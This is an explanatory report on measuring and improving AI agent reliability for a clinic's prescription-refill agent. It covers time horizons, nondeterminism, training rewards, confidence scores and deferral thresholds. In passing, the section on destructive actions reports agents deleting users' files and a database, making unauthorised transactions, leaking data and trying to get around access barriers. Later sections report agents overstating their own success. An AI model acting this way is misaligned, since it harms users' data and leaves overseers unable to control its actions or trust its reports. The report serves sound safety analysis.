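An agent with a falling hazard rate is more reliable on tasks longer than its 50% horizon than an agent with the same horizon and a constant hazard rate. But it is less reliable on shorter tasks, because more of its failures come early. A falling hazard rate is therefore worse for anyone who needs high reliability. The table shows the effect for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. In the last column, I set the slope of METR's logistic curve to give the same 80% horizon as the Weibull curve.

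| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 26 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 30 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | Less than 1 second | 3 seconds |

The Weibull and logistic curves are almost the same down to the 90% horizon, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of more than two, and their 99.9% horizons by a factor of more than four. Telling the curves apart would take thousands of separate tasks of about half a minute each.

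METR's data aren't enough to tell which curve is right. In March 2026 METR tried about a dozen ways of fitting the results and tested each on tasks it had left out of the fitting. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, but the Weibull curve and METR's usual method did nearly as well. For Opus 4.6, the choice changed the estimated 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

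In one of the alternatives, METR multiplied the logistic curve by 0.995, which caps the success rate at 99.5% however short the task is. It took the idea from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. With this cap, a 99.9% horizon does not exist, so the clinic could not reach that reliability by giving the agent smaller jobs. It would need something else, such as a check on the agent's work.

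### Differences between tasks

METR's results record whether each attempt passed, but not when a failed attempt went wrong. The hazard rate in these models comes from comparing short tasks with different, longer ones. A falling hazard rate therefore doesn't show that agents make fewer mistakes as a run goes on.

METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six attempts at a task would have had the same result only 3% of the time. A 50% horizon therefore describes an average over tasks, including many that an agent always completes and many that it always fails.

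*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI models. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, the attempts either all passed or all failed. That figure would have been about 60% if attempts were independent and a model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human.

Such differences can produce a falling hazard rate on their own. Suppose an agent fails at 1% of steps on half of its tasks and at 10% on the other half. Its average chance of failing at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, 82% of the runs on the easier tasks are still going, but only 12% of those on the harder ones. Most of the remaining runs are now on easier tasks, so the average chance of failing at the next step falls to 2.2%. After 50 steps it is 1.1%, even though the agent's failure rate on each kind of task hasn't changed.

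The same thing happens when researchers compare tasks of different lengths, because they average over easier and harder tasks at every length. Ord raised the possibility that the human results reflect a similar mixture, of people with different abilities. This explanation seems at least as plausible for the agents, given how sharply GPT-5's tasks divided.

Errors in the data can also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Some hard tasks are therefore recorded as short. The logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on these tasks because it predicts near-certain success on very short ones. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better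 than the real ones. With those few failures removed, the fitted curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

For the clinic, telling random failures from consistent ones matters more than the choice of formula, because shortening the job reduces random failures but won't help much with the kinds of request the agent always gets wrong.

### Criticism of the horizons

Extrapolations from a 50% horizon are also subject to the uncertainty in that horizon. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, pointed out that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and attributed the width to a shortage of tasks long enough to challenge the model. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by 40% to just over seven hours, almost entirely because of a handful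 of machine-learning tasks. In May 2026 METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human times, which METR's calculation treats as exact. Counting people who failed a task as well as those who finished it raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis, which makes sense because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect their rate of growth.

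Nguyen and Fithian's main criticism is that METR's curve assumes each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They dropped this assumption and estimated each task's difficulty based on which models passed it, much as examiners judge a question's difficulty by which students get it right. Difficulty rose steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with far less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's did, but the improvement was mostly for GPT-4-era models, whose horizons lay in or near the flat region. For the strongest models the two methods gave nearly the same results, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

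The flat region is a problem for the clinic, though, because a repeat prescription probably takes a doctor a few minutes. In that range, human time barely predicted which software tasks an AI would find hard, and we have no reason to expect it to be a better predictor for prescriptions.

Test tasks may also represent real work poorly. METR's tasks are self-contained, with instructions that a newcomer could follow and a result that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading models on 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours,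 which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. That implies a horizon of about 12 minutes on real work.

There is some doubt about the size of this gap. Naam inferred METR's measurements of these models from a different index of capability instead of using METR's own figures. He also acknowledges that some of the companies' real tasks may have been impossible. If 15% were, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and under a constant hazard rate that would cut its 80% horizon by nearly three-quarters. This would still not explain a factor of 33, so a published horizon probably overstates the length of task an agent could complete as reliably on a clinic's own records.

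### Counting steps instead of human time

Other researchers measure task length by what the agent does rather than by how long a person would take. *Beyond pass@1*, a study from March 2026 with 23,392 runs, found that success fell faster with task length than it would if errors were independent. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, from September, found that the hazard rate rises during a run, perhaps because an early mistake makes later ones more likely. HORIZON, from April, gathered more than 3,100 trajectories, step-by-step records that can show where a run went wrong, unlike a pass or fail mark.

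The hazard rate can rise with each step and still fall with human time, as it does in METR's data, because steps and human minutes are different units. METR notes that agents take fewer actions than people do, partly because they can often write a program in one go. Suppose the number of steps grows with the square root of human time, so that a task four times as long for a person takes an agent only twice as many steps. Converting from steps to human time then leaves a Weibull curve a Weibull curve but halves k. An agent with a k of 1.2 in steps, a gently rising hazard, would have a k of 0.6 in human time, a falling one. Nobody has shown that steps grow in exactly this way, but any relationship in which they grow more slowly than human time would narrow the disagreement.

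The studies also used different tasks and models. Counting steps has a drawback too, because the number of steps depends partly on how the run is going. An agent that is stuck will often keep trying things, so long runs include many that were already going badly. This can make length seem to cause failure when difficulty causes both. Human time doesn't have this problem, since METR sets it independently of the agent's run.

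The refill agent takes 12 steps on every request, so the clinic avoids that difficulty and can examine the hazard directly by recording the step at which each failed request first went wrong. Some steps are harder than others, so the clinic should also give the agent the same small task, such as comparing two doses, early in some runs and late in others. If the agent does worse late in a run, splitting the job into shorter runs that each start afresh should help. If it does equally well, two runs of six steps will fail as often as one run of 12.

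The shape of the curve matters most if the clinic goes ahead with the full review of a patient's medicines. If a review takes 120 steps and the agent still fails on 1.2% of 12-step jobs, it would fail on 11% of reviews with a constant hazard rate, 5% with a k of 0.6, and 17% with a k of 1.2. All three curves fit the clinic's existing results equally well, so it would have to test the agent on complete reviews to find out which is closest.

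## Choosing and training a model for reliability

Giving an agent shorter jobs doesn't improve the underlying model. Developers can reduce the variation between a model's runs and train it to avoid particular errors. The clinic can choose which model to use and decide which steps need a model at all.

### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It scores every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature T, the probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T).

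Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives the right dose a probability of 98% and a wrong dose 2%, so the right dose is 49 times as likely. Temperature 0.5 squares this ratio, so the wrong dose comes up about once in 2,400 runs. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the wrong dose should never appear.

In practice, answers vary even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation to rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total rounds to 1,010.

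The order of the additions varies because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the size of the batch. The number of other people using the server can therefore change the rounding, and a tiny change is enough to swap the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores. Many engineers thought the order varied because a graphics chip has many cores, which finish their work at unpredictable times. Horace He shows that this isn't the main cause, since a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time.

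Thinking Machines asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then rewrote the calculations to be batch-invariant, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best deterministic version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the ordinary software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes bringing the method to SGLang, an open program for running models.

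The clinic could use this method if it ran an open model on its own server, but with a commercial model it would depend on the provider. The clinic may not even be able to turn sampling off, because Rabanser and colleagues note that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, don't let users set the temperature.

### Repeatable errors

Both of Feynman's birthplaces were correct, so a different answer isn't always a worse one. And an identical answer can be wrong every time.

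Suppose a clinic's model chooses between two doses for each of the same 1,000 patients every month. For 990 patients it gives the right dose a probability of 99%, and for the other ten, only 40%. Sampling at temperature 1 would produce about 16 wrong doses a month. At temperature zero, the model would get the 990 right and the other ten wrong. Those errors would recur every month, so the clinic could find them more easily, but the same ten patients would get the wrong dose each time.

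Deterministic software guarantees the same result only for identical inputs, so a patient who words the same request differently may get a different result. Testers learn nothing by running one request five times on such software, so they should use the extra runs to try different wordings. Determinism mainly helps people who investigate a failure, because they can replay it exactly.

### What training rewards

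Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. If every success scores 1 and every failure scores 0, training maximises the average success rate and penalises a wrong drug dose no more than a request filed in the wrong folder.

One agent might complete 99.9% of requests and write a wrong dose on the other 0.1%. Another might complete 90%, pass the other 10% to a doctor and never write a wrong dose. The first has the higher average success rate. If each completed request earns one point and each request passed to a doctor earns none, the developer would have to subtract about 100 points for each wrong dose to make training favour the second agent.

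Risk-sensitive objectives give more weight to the worst results. One, conditional value at risk, comes from finance and averages only the worst runs, such as the bottom 1%. With the same 100-point penalty, the first agent averages −9.1 on its worst 1% of runs and the second averages 0, so the second is now clearly better by this measure.

Penalizing an error has no effect if the error never happens during training. If an agent writes a wrong dose once in 100,000 runs and training lasts for 50,000 runs, there is a 61% chance that the error never comes up, so the developer has to create situations that make it likely. Excessive penalties can also teach an agent to pass every case to a doctor, because that avoids them all.

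Long tasks weaken the signal further. A score of zero doesn't show which step was wrong, and a task with 120 steps has many more places for the error to be than one with 12. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents, found that researchers increasingly respond by scoring individual steps. It warns that the step scores used in training and testing may share the same assumptions about what counts as progress. For instance, if the clinic tested its agent with the same grader used to train it, the test would probably miss whatever the grader missed in training.

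#### Rewarding success on every attempt

A developer can also train directly for pass^k by running each task eight times and giving a reward only if all eight runs succeed. This favors improvement on tasks the agent already completes most of the time. Going from 90% to 95% on a task raises pass^8 from 43% to 66%, while going from 30% to 35% leaves it close to zero. Rewarding at least one success in eight runs instead favors improvement on tasks the agent usually fails, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time already earns that reward almost every time and can gain little more by improving.

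The stricter reward is a poor way to teach a new skill because an agent with a 30% success rate would earn it about once in 15,000 groups of eight runs. It makes more sense to train for average success first and switch to the stricter reward once the agent usually succeeds.

#### Rewarding the same answer to different wordings

Agents that fail when a user rephrases a request could learn from sets of paraphrases, with a reward for treating them all alike. The reward also has to include correctness, because otherwise an agent could earn it by refusing every request. Training a model towards its own most common answer has a similar flaw, since that answer may be wrong. If the model writes 10 mg for seven wordings out of ten and 20 mg for the other three, it will learn to write 10 mg every time, even if the patient needs 20 mg.

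Some differences in wording matter. "My usual tablets" and "the tablets I had before I went into hospital" may mean different doses, and an agent that has learned to ignore phrasing could miss the difference. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that training for consistency may discourage the exploration that helps a model find better strategies.

### Training against destructive actions

OpenAI trains its coding models not to destroy users' work. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), these models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered changes a user had made during a run. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during training, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. Simulating the user lets the model encounter a rare situation often enough to learn from it.

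OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives results for four models. The last two columns come from a harder test, in which the model has to undo its own changes without touching the user's after a long run.

| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Undid its own changes perfectly | Preserved the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76% | 9% | 18% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 88% | 1% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 86% | 18% | 53% |
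| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 52% | 57% |

GPT-5.3-Codex improved on the behaviour OpenAI had targeted but got worse at a closely related one. OpenAI later trained its models on the second behaviour too, and GPT-5.5 did much better at it, although it still failed to preserve the user's work 43% of the time. The clinic shouldn't assume that a model trained not to overwrite code will be equally careful with prescriptions.

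OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of the next release, avoided overwriting data in 83% of tasks, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. Each model both avoided overwriting data and finished the task correctly only 44% of the time. Earlier models had taken the test with extra prompts that urged caution, but OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to do without them so that it could work more independently. The tasks are deliberately difficult, so failure rates in ordinary use should be much lower, but they are not zero. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) recounts a report by Matt Shumer, the head of an AI company, that Sol wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a clean-up.

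In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported large improvements on simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. OpenAI ran the test with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation.

| Outcome | Sol | Sol with policy | Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
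| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy reduced Sol's unauthorised transactions almost as much as replacing Sol with Astra did. A clinic that can't afford the newest model could therefore get much of the benefit from a clear rule about when to ask for permission, at least for actions as easy to recognise as a purchase. The policy did less to prevent data leaks, perhaps because an agent can reveal private information without recognising that it needs permission.

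Some of Astra's improvement extends beyond the situations in its training. In a test that OpenAI built after training, each model ran into a barrier, such as a message denying it access. Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI warns that a test with no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Even within the same setting, 500 runs with no destructive actions would show only that the rate of such actions was probably below 0.6%.

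Anthropic's models have also improved. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates on a test of destructive actions in live systems: 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 is the model that deleted PocketOS's database. Progress has not been steady here either. Anthropic rated the later Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment and acknowledged that it still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions. The two companies use different tests, so their rates don't show whose models are safer.

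### Will capability bring reliability by itself?

The evidence is mixed on whether models become reliable just by becoming more capable. If they do, a clinic could wait for the next one. In support, METR's 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at similar rates, and newer models break fewer rules in the Princeton tests. But in the same tests, overall reliability has risen far less than accuracy, and smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones.

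Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that reliability is not redundant with accuracy. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence. But today's models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, so two models with the same accuracy can still differ as much as the erratic and predictable agents did. They expect this to continue because researchers keep making harder benchmarks as models improve.

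That last argument holds for the field as a whole but not for a clinic, because repeat prescriptions don't get harder when benchmarks do. When the task stays the same, accuracy can approach 100%, which leaves less room for consistency to vary. The Princeton score for outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1 at 80% accuracy, but it can't fall below 0.96 at 99%.

However, high accuracy doesn't limit how much harm the remaining failures do. An agent that is 99.9% accurate still fails on 100 of every 100,000 requests, and the clinic's target allows only one of those failures to result in a patient receiving the wrong drug or dose.

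Growth in time horizons suggests how fast failures on a fixed task might fall. With a constant hazard rate, doubling the horizon roughly halves the failure rate on a short task, so if horizons double every 3.6 months, a tenfold reduction in failures takes about a year. With a Weibull k of 0.6, it takes about 20 months. If the success rate is capped at 99.5%, as in one version of METR's model, waiting for better models won't bring the failure rate below 0.5%.

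Rabanser and colleagues similarly expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. For that reason, they reject the forecast given by a straight line through their reliability scores, which would reach 100% in about three years. The disagreement is mostly about how long each reduction takes and whether it needs work aimed specifically at reliability.

The drop in broken rules is weaker evidence for waiting than it looks, because developers have trained directly against some of these failures. OpenAI's models got better at undoing only their own changes after OpenAI trained them to, while Sol got slightly worse at avoiding overwrites despite being more capable. Model size is not a clear guide either. Luna, the smallest version of GPT-5.6, overwrote data more often than Sol, but the mid-sized Terra had fewer misaligned outcomes than Sol in the office tests.

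A better test would run the same job thousands of times on successive models and record the severity of each failure. If dangerous failures fell as fast as harmless ones, even in models whose developers had not trained against dangerous failures, the case for waiting would be strong. Comparing models with equal accuracy but different training would also help. Until someone runs these tests, the most plausible view is that greater capability removes many errors caused by not understanding the task, while reducing errors of haste and overreach takes separate training. The clinic should choose between models by testing them on its own requests, not assume that the newest or largest is the safest.

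### Narrowing the task

The clinic can also give the model a narrower, more structured task. The Princeton team found that reliability improved more on structured customer service tasks than on open-ended questions, and suggested that the structure itself may make consistent behaviour easier.

Many of the refill agent's 12 steps don't need a language model. Ordinary code can find a patient by identification number, compare two doses or check the date of a blood test. If code handled nine of the steps without error, and each of the other three still succeeded 99.9% of the time, about three requests a day would go wrong instead of 12.

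The real benefit could be smaller, because the model probably makes most of its errors on the steps that are hardest to turn into code. If 10 of the 12 daily failures came from reading hospital letters and patients' messages, replacing the other steps would prevent only two. Code can be wrong too, and a mistaken rule affects every patient it covers. But a pharmacist can check a written rule once, and programmers can test it on every drug on the clinic's list.

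Code also handles unanticipated situations poorly, such as a letter that asks for a lower dose until the patient's next appointment. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a compromise, which they call speculative, where an agent explores different strategies during development and then follows one consistent plan in use. At the clinic, an agent might work through old requests in a copy of the system. Staff would choose the best procedure it finds, and the order of steps would then be fixed in code. The model would still read the letters, but it could no longer skip the blood test. Chen and colleagues report that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can complete, so this kind of engineering may achieve more than changing the model.

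The clinic could also use a smaller model trained only on prescription renewals. If the clinic runs the model on its own server, it can use batch-invariant calculations and keep the same version for as long as it likes, so 300 days of test results would still apply on day 301. The clinic would have to maintain the model, and its old records might contain few examples of rare drugs. The model's training may also cover too little of the rest of medicine for it to detect requests outside its task, such as a message that asks for a refill and mentions chest pain in passing.

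## Deciding when the system should hand over to a person

Any model the clinic chooses will be unable to handle some requests, such as the refill request that also mentions chest pain. The refill agent can defer these, which means it declines to act and passes the case to a person. Every deferral takes staff time, so the clinic has to decide how doubtful a request must be before the agent defers it.

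### The cost of an error and the cost of a review

The standard rule comes from pattern recognition research. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a machine should reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits him with the cost-based version of the problem.

Let p be the chance that the agent is right about a request. If it acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of an error. If it defers, the clinic pays for a review. So the agent should act only if:

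(1 − p) × cost of an error < cost of a review

Suppose a clinic scores the burden of a review as 5 and the harm of an error as 500. Then 1 − p has to be below 5/500, or 1%, so the agent should act only when it is more than 99% likely to be right. For a drug where the harm of an error scores 50,000, the threshold rises to 99.99%.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of input. The clinic could similarly use past results to set a threshold for each group of drugs, although it will have few results for the rare ones.

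### Ranking requests by confidence

A stricter threshold leaves the agent with fewer cases and usually fewer errors among them. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases a system keeps and risk as the error rate among those cases.

The refill agent gets about 1.2% of its 1,000 daily requests wrong, or 12 a day. Suppose it defers the 10% of requests it is least confident about, and that these 100 requests contain 70% of the errors (both figures are invented). The agent handles the other 900 and gets 3.6 of them wrong, so its coverage is 90% and its risk is 0.4%. If the pharmacist who reviews the deferred requests misses 5% of the 8.4 errors among them, another 0.42 errors get through, for a total of about four a day.

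At the costs above, 12 errors a day would cost the clinic 6,000. With deferral, it pays 500 for reviews and about 2,010 for the remaining errors. Sending every request to the pharmacist would cost 5,300, even if she still caught 95% of the errors, because she would spend most of her time on requests that were already right.

These savings depend on discrimination, which is how well the agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Under the 99% rule, an agent that reported 98.8% confidence on every request would defer all 1,000. Poor calibration is easier to correct for. If an agent reported 60% confidence on requests it nearly always got right and 50% on the doubtful ones, the clinic could learn this from past cases and set the threshold at 55%.

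In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks, then asked a fresh copy of each model to estimate the chance that the finished work was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, but it had succeeded on 35% of tasks. A statistical correction that maps stated confidence to actual success rates cut the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the correction does not change how the tasks rank by confidence, so discrimination stayed at 0.58, only slightly better than chance.

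### Where confidence comes from

#### Asking the model

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small open models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels such as "certain", and a choice between answering and passing. Confidence on the same questions was only weakly correlated across formats, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.25. About 87% of the numerical scores were 90 or higher, so they were of little use for ranking answers by confidence.

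Larger models working as agents have the same problem. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% success and achieved 22%, while Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. Copies that saw only the task, before any work had begun, were slightly better at telling successes from failures than copies that reviewed the result. The difference was within the noise for each model but went the same way for all three, perhaps because a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewing copy's confidence. Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs made it less overconfident and also seemed to make it better at telling successes from failures for Claude and Gemini, though not for GPT.

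An agent's confidence is also harder to judge over a long run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that knew only the step number. Averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs. The paper shows that an agent can be well calibrated about each step and still be wrong about the whole run, because errors at different steps are related. The clinic should therefore test the score it uses to decide when to defer, and take that score before the agent changes the prescription.

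#### Repeating the request

Another approach is to run the request several times and count how often the answers agree. Ghosh and colleagues compared methods on 842 questions and measured their resolution, which is how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among ten answers had about twice the resolution of stated confidence, but also about twice the calibration error. Stated confidence looked well calibrated mainly because its corrected scores stayed near the models' average success rate of 28%.

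Agreement among repeated attempts works less well for agents that rarely vary. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) found that two closed frontier models repeated the same tool call 94% to 96% of the time. Agreement among five attempts had a discrimination score of only 0.57 to 0.62 for these models, compared with 0.76 to 0.81 for a more variable family. We would expect this if most of the errors are misconceptions.

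#### Reading the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict success from the numbers inside a model as it works. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested two kinds of probe on small open models that wrote shell commands, database queries and Python over up to ten turns. The better probe had a discrimination score of 0.70 to 0.84, depending on the model and task, and always beat methods based on the probabilities of the model's output. The researchers did not test the models' stated confidence.

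A probe may learn which questions tend to be hard without detecting anything about the model's knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 tests of factual recall, a simple classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe became useful. The refill agent's probe might similarly learn that liquid medicines cause trouble, which would help until the clinic started to prescribe something new.

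For commercial models, which users can't probe, Zhao and colleagues had a second, open model read the same context and score the proposed action. On 139 solutions to hard coding problems, the second model's scores separated correct from incorrect solutions better than the first model's stated confidence did, with a discrimination of 0.83 against 0.60. Across their datasets, setting aside the half of actions with the lowest scores raised accuracy on the rest by 5 to 30 percentage points. The method failed on a customer-service benchmark where most errors were omissions. It would probably not detect that the refill agent had never looked up a blood test, because there would be no action to score.

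#### What the clinic could expect

The last column below gives the estimated share of errors that the refill agent would catch by deferring the 10% of requests it is least confident about, assuming that the confidence scores for correctly and incorrectly handled requests follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Source of confidence | Discrimination | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Stated after the task (Kaddour and colleagues) | 0.51–0.58 | 11–16% |
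| Agreement, models that rarely vary (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.57–0.62 | 15–20% |
| Agreement, more variable models (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.76–0.81 | 38–47% |
| Better of two probes (Mammen and colleagues) | 0.70–0.84 | 29–54% |
| Refill agent (invented) | 0.90 | 70% |

The studies used different models and tasks, so the rows are only loosely comparable. Still, the invented figure of 70% is better than any of these methods would achieve. Repeat prescriptions are more uniform than coding problems, which may help. The clinic can also defer for reasons unrelated to confidence, such as a hospital letter that arrived after the last renewal.

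### Conformal risk control

The clinic could pick a threshold that worked well on past requests, but it might have worked by luck. Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee. *CORA* (2026) applies it to an agent that operates a phone, to limit how often the agent carries out harmful actions. For the refill agent, it would work like this:

1. The clinic collects n past requests with known correct outcomes, none of which it used to build the agent.
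2. It runs the agent on them without letting it change anything, and records the agent's confidence and whether it was right.
3. For each possible threshold, it counts the errors on requests where the agent's confidence was high enough to act.
4. It chooses the lowest threshold at which (errors + 1)/(n + 1) is no greater than α, the error rate it will accept.

The formula is a special case of one in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026). Adding one to the number of errors treats the next request as if it will go wrong. With 999 past requests and a limit of 0.5%, the clinic can accept at most four errors, since (4 + 1)/1,000 is 0.5%. The agent would make about 12 errors if it acted on every request, so the threshold has to rise until at least eight of the requests it would get wrong go to the pharmacist.

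The chance that the agent acts on the next request and gets it wrong is guaranteed to be at most α. This holds even if the agent's confidence is badly calibrated or nearly useless, although the agent will then have to defer far more requests.

According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), this probability averages over both the choice of past requests and the next request. An unlucky sample of past requests could therefore set the threshold too low. The guarantee also averages over patients, so the agent could meet the limit while getting one rare drug wrong every time.

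The limit applies to errors as a share of all requests, and the clinic can't simply apply it to the error rate among requests the agent handles. Raising the threshold never adds errors to the total, but it can raise the error rate among handled requests if it removes mostly correct ones. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that if raising the threshold can increase the risk being measured, the actual risk can exceed the limit by almost any amount. Other versions of the method can limit the error rate among handled requests.

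Very strict limits need a lot of data. For a limit of one in 100,000, the clinic would need at least 99,999 past requests and a threshold that let through no errors among them. This is about a third of the 300,000 requests that testing required, but only because the guarantee holds on average, not with 95% confidence.

#### When conditions change

The method assumes that past and future requests are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new record system, a new version of the model or a wave of winter infections could break this assumption.

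Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another where the model's ordinary error rate was above the target. The accepted answers missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. A version that adjusted its threshold as results came in did no better. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) presented medical and arithmetic questions in a deliberately unfavourable order. Conformal risk control exceeded its limit in 4 of 16 tests, compared with 14 for a fixed threshold. However, it refused every question in nine of the tests, so all four failures came from the seven tests where it answered anything.

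Other AI systems can also change the conditions. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies a related method that produces a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. Researchers calibrated a model working alone and then let it read other agents' answers. When those agents all gave the same wrong answer, the model's sets included the right answer 74% of the time, down from 90%, even though the questions had not changed. The clinic should set the threshold again if it later lets the refill agent read another agent's notes.

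Kotte also derives the smallest share of cases any such method must defer. If the ordinary error rate is μ and the target error rate among handled cases is α, the minimum is (μ − α)/(1 − α). To cut its error rate from 1.2% to 0.4%, the refill agent must defer at least 0.8% of requests, or about eight a day. It currently defers 100 a day to get the same result, so a better confidence score could save the pharmacist most of her reviews.

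### Giving credit for "I don't know"

An agent may fail to defer because its training and tests rewarded guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make this argument about false statements by language models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

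They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a chance p of being right then expects to score:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only if p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 99 points for the clinic's target of 99%. Chow's rule gives the same 99-to-1 ratio for the clinic. Acting correctly saves a review, worth 5, while acting wrongly costs 500 instead of 5, a loss of 495, which is 99 times the saving.

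Some newer tests penalise wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge that the testing company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, deducts one point for a wrong answer and none for declining to answer. This is equivalent to a target of 50%, which is far too low for prescriptions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests open models on stated rules with penalties of up to 4 points, equivalent to a target of up to 80%.

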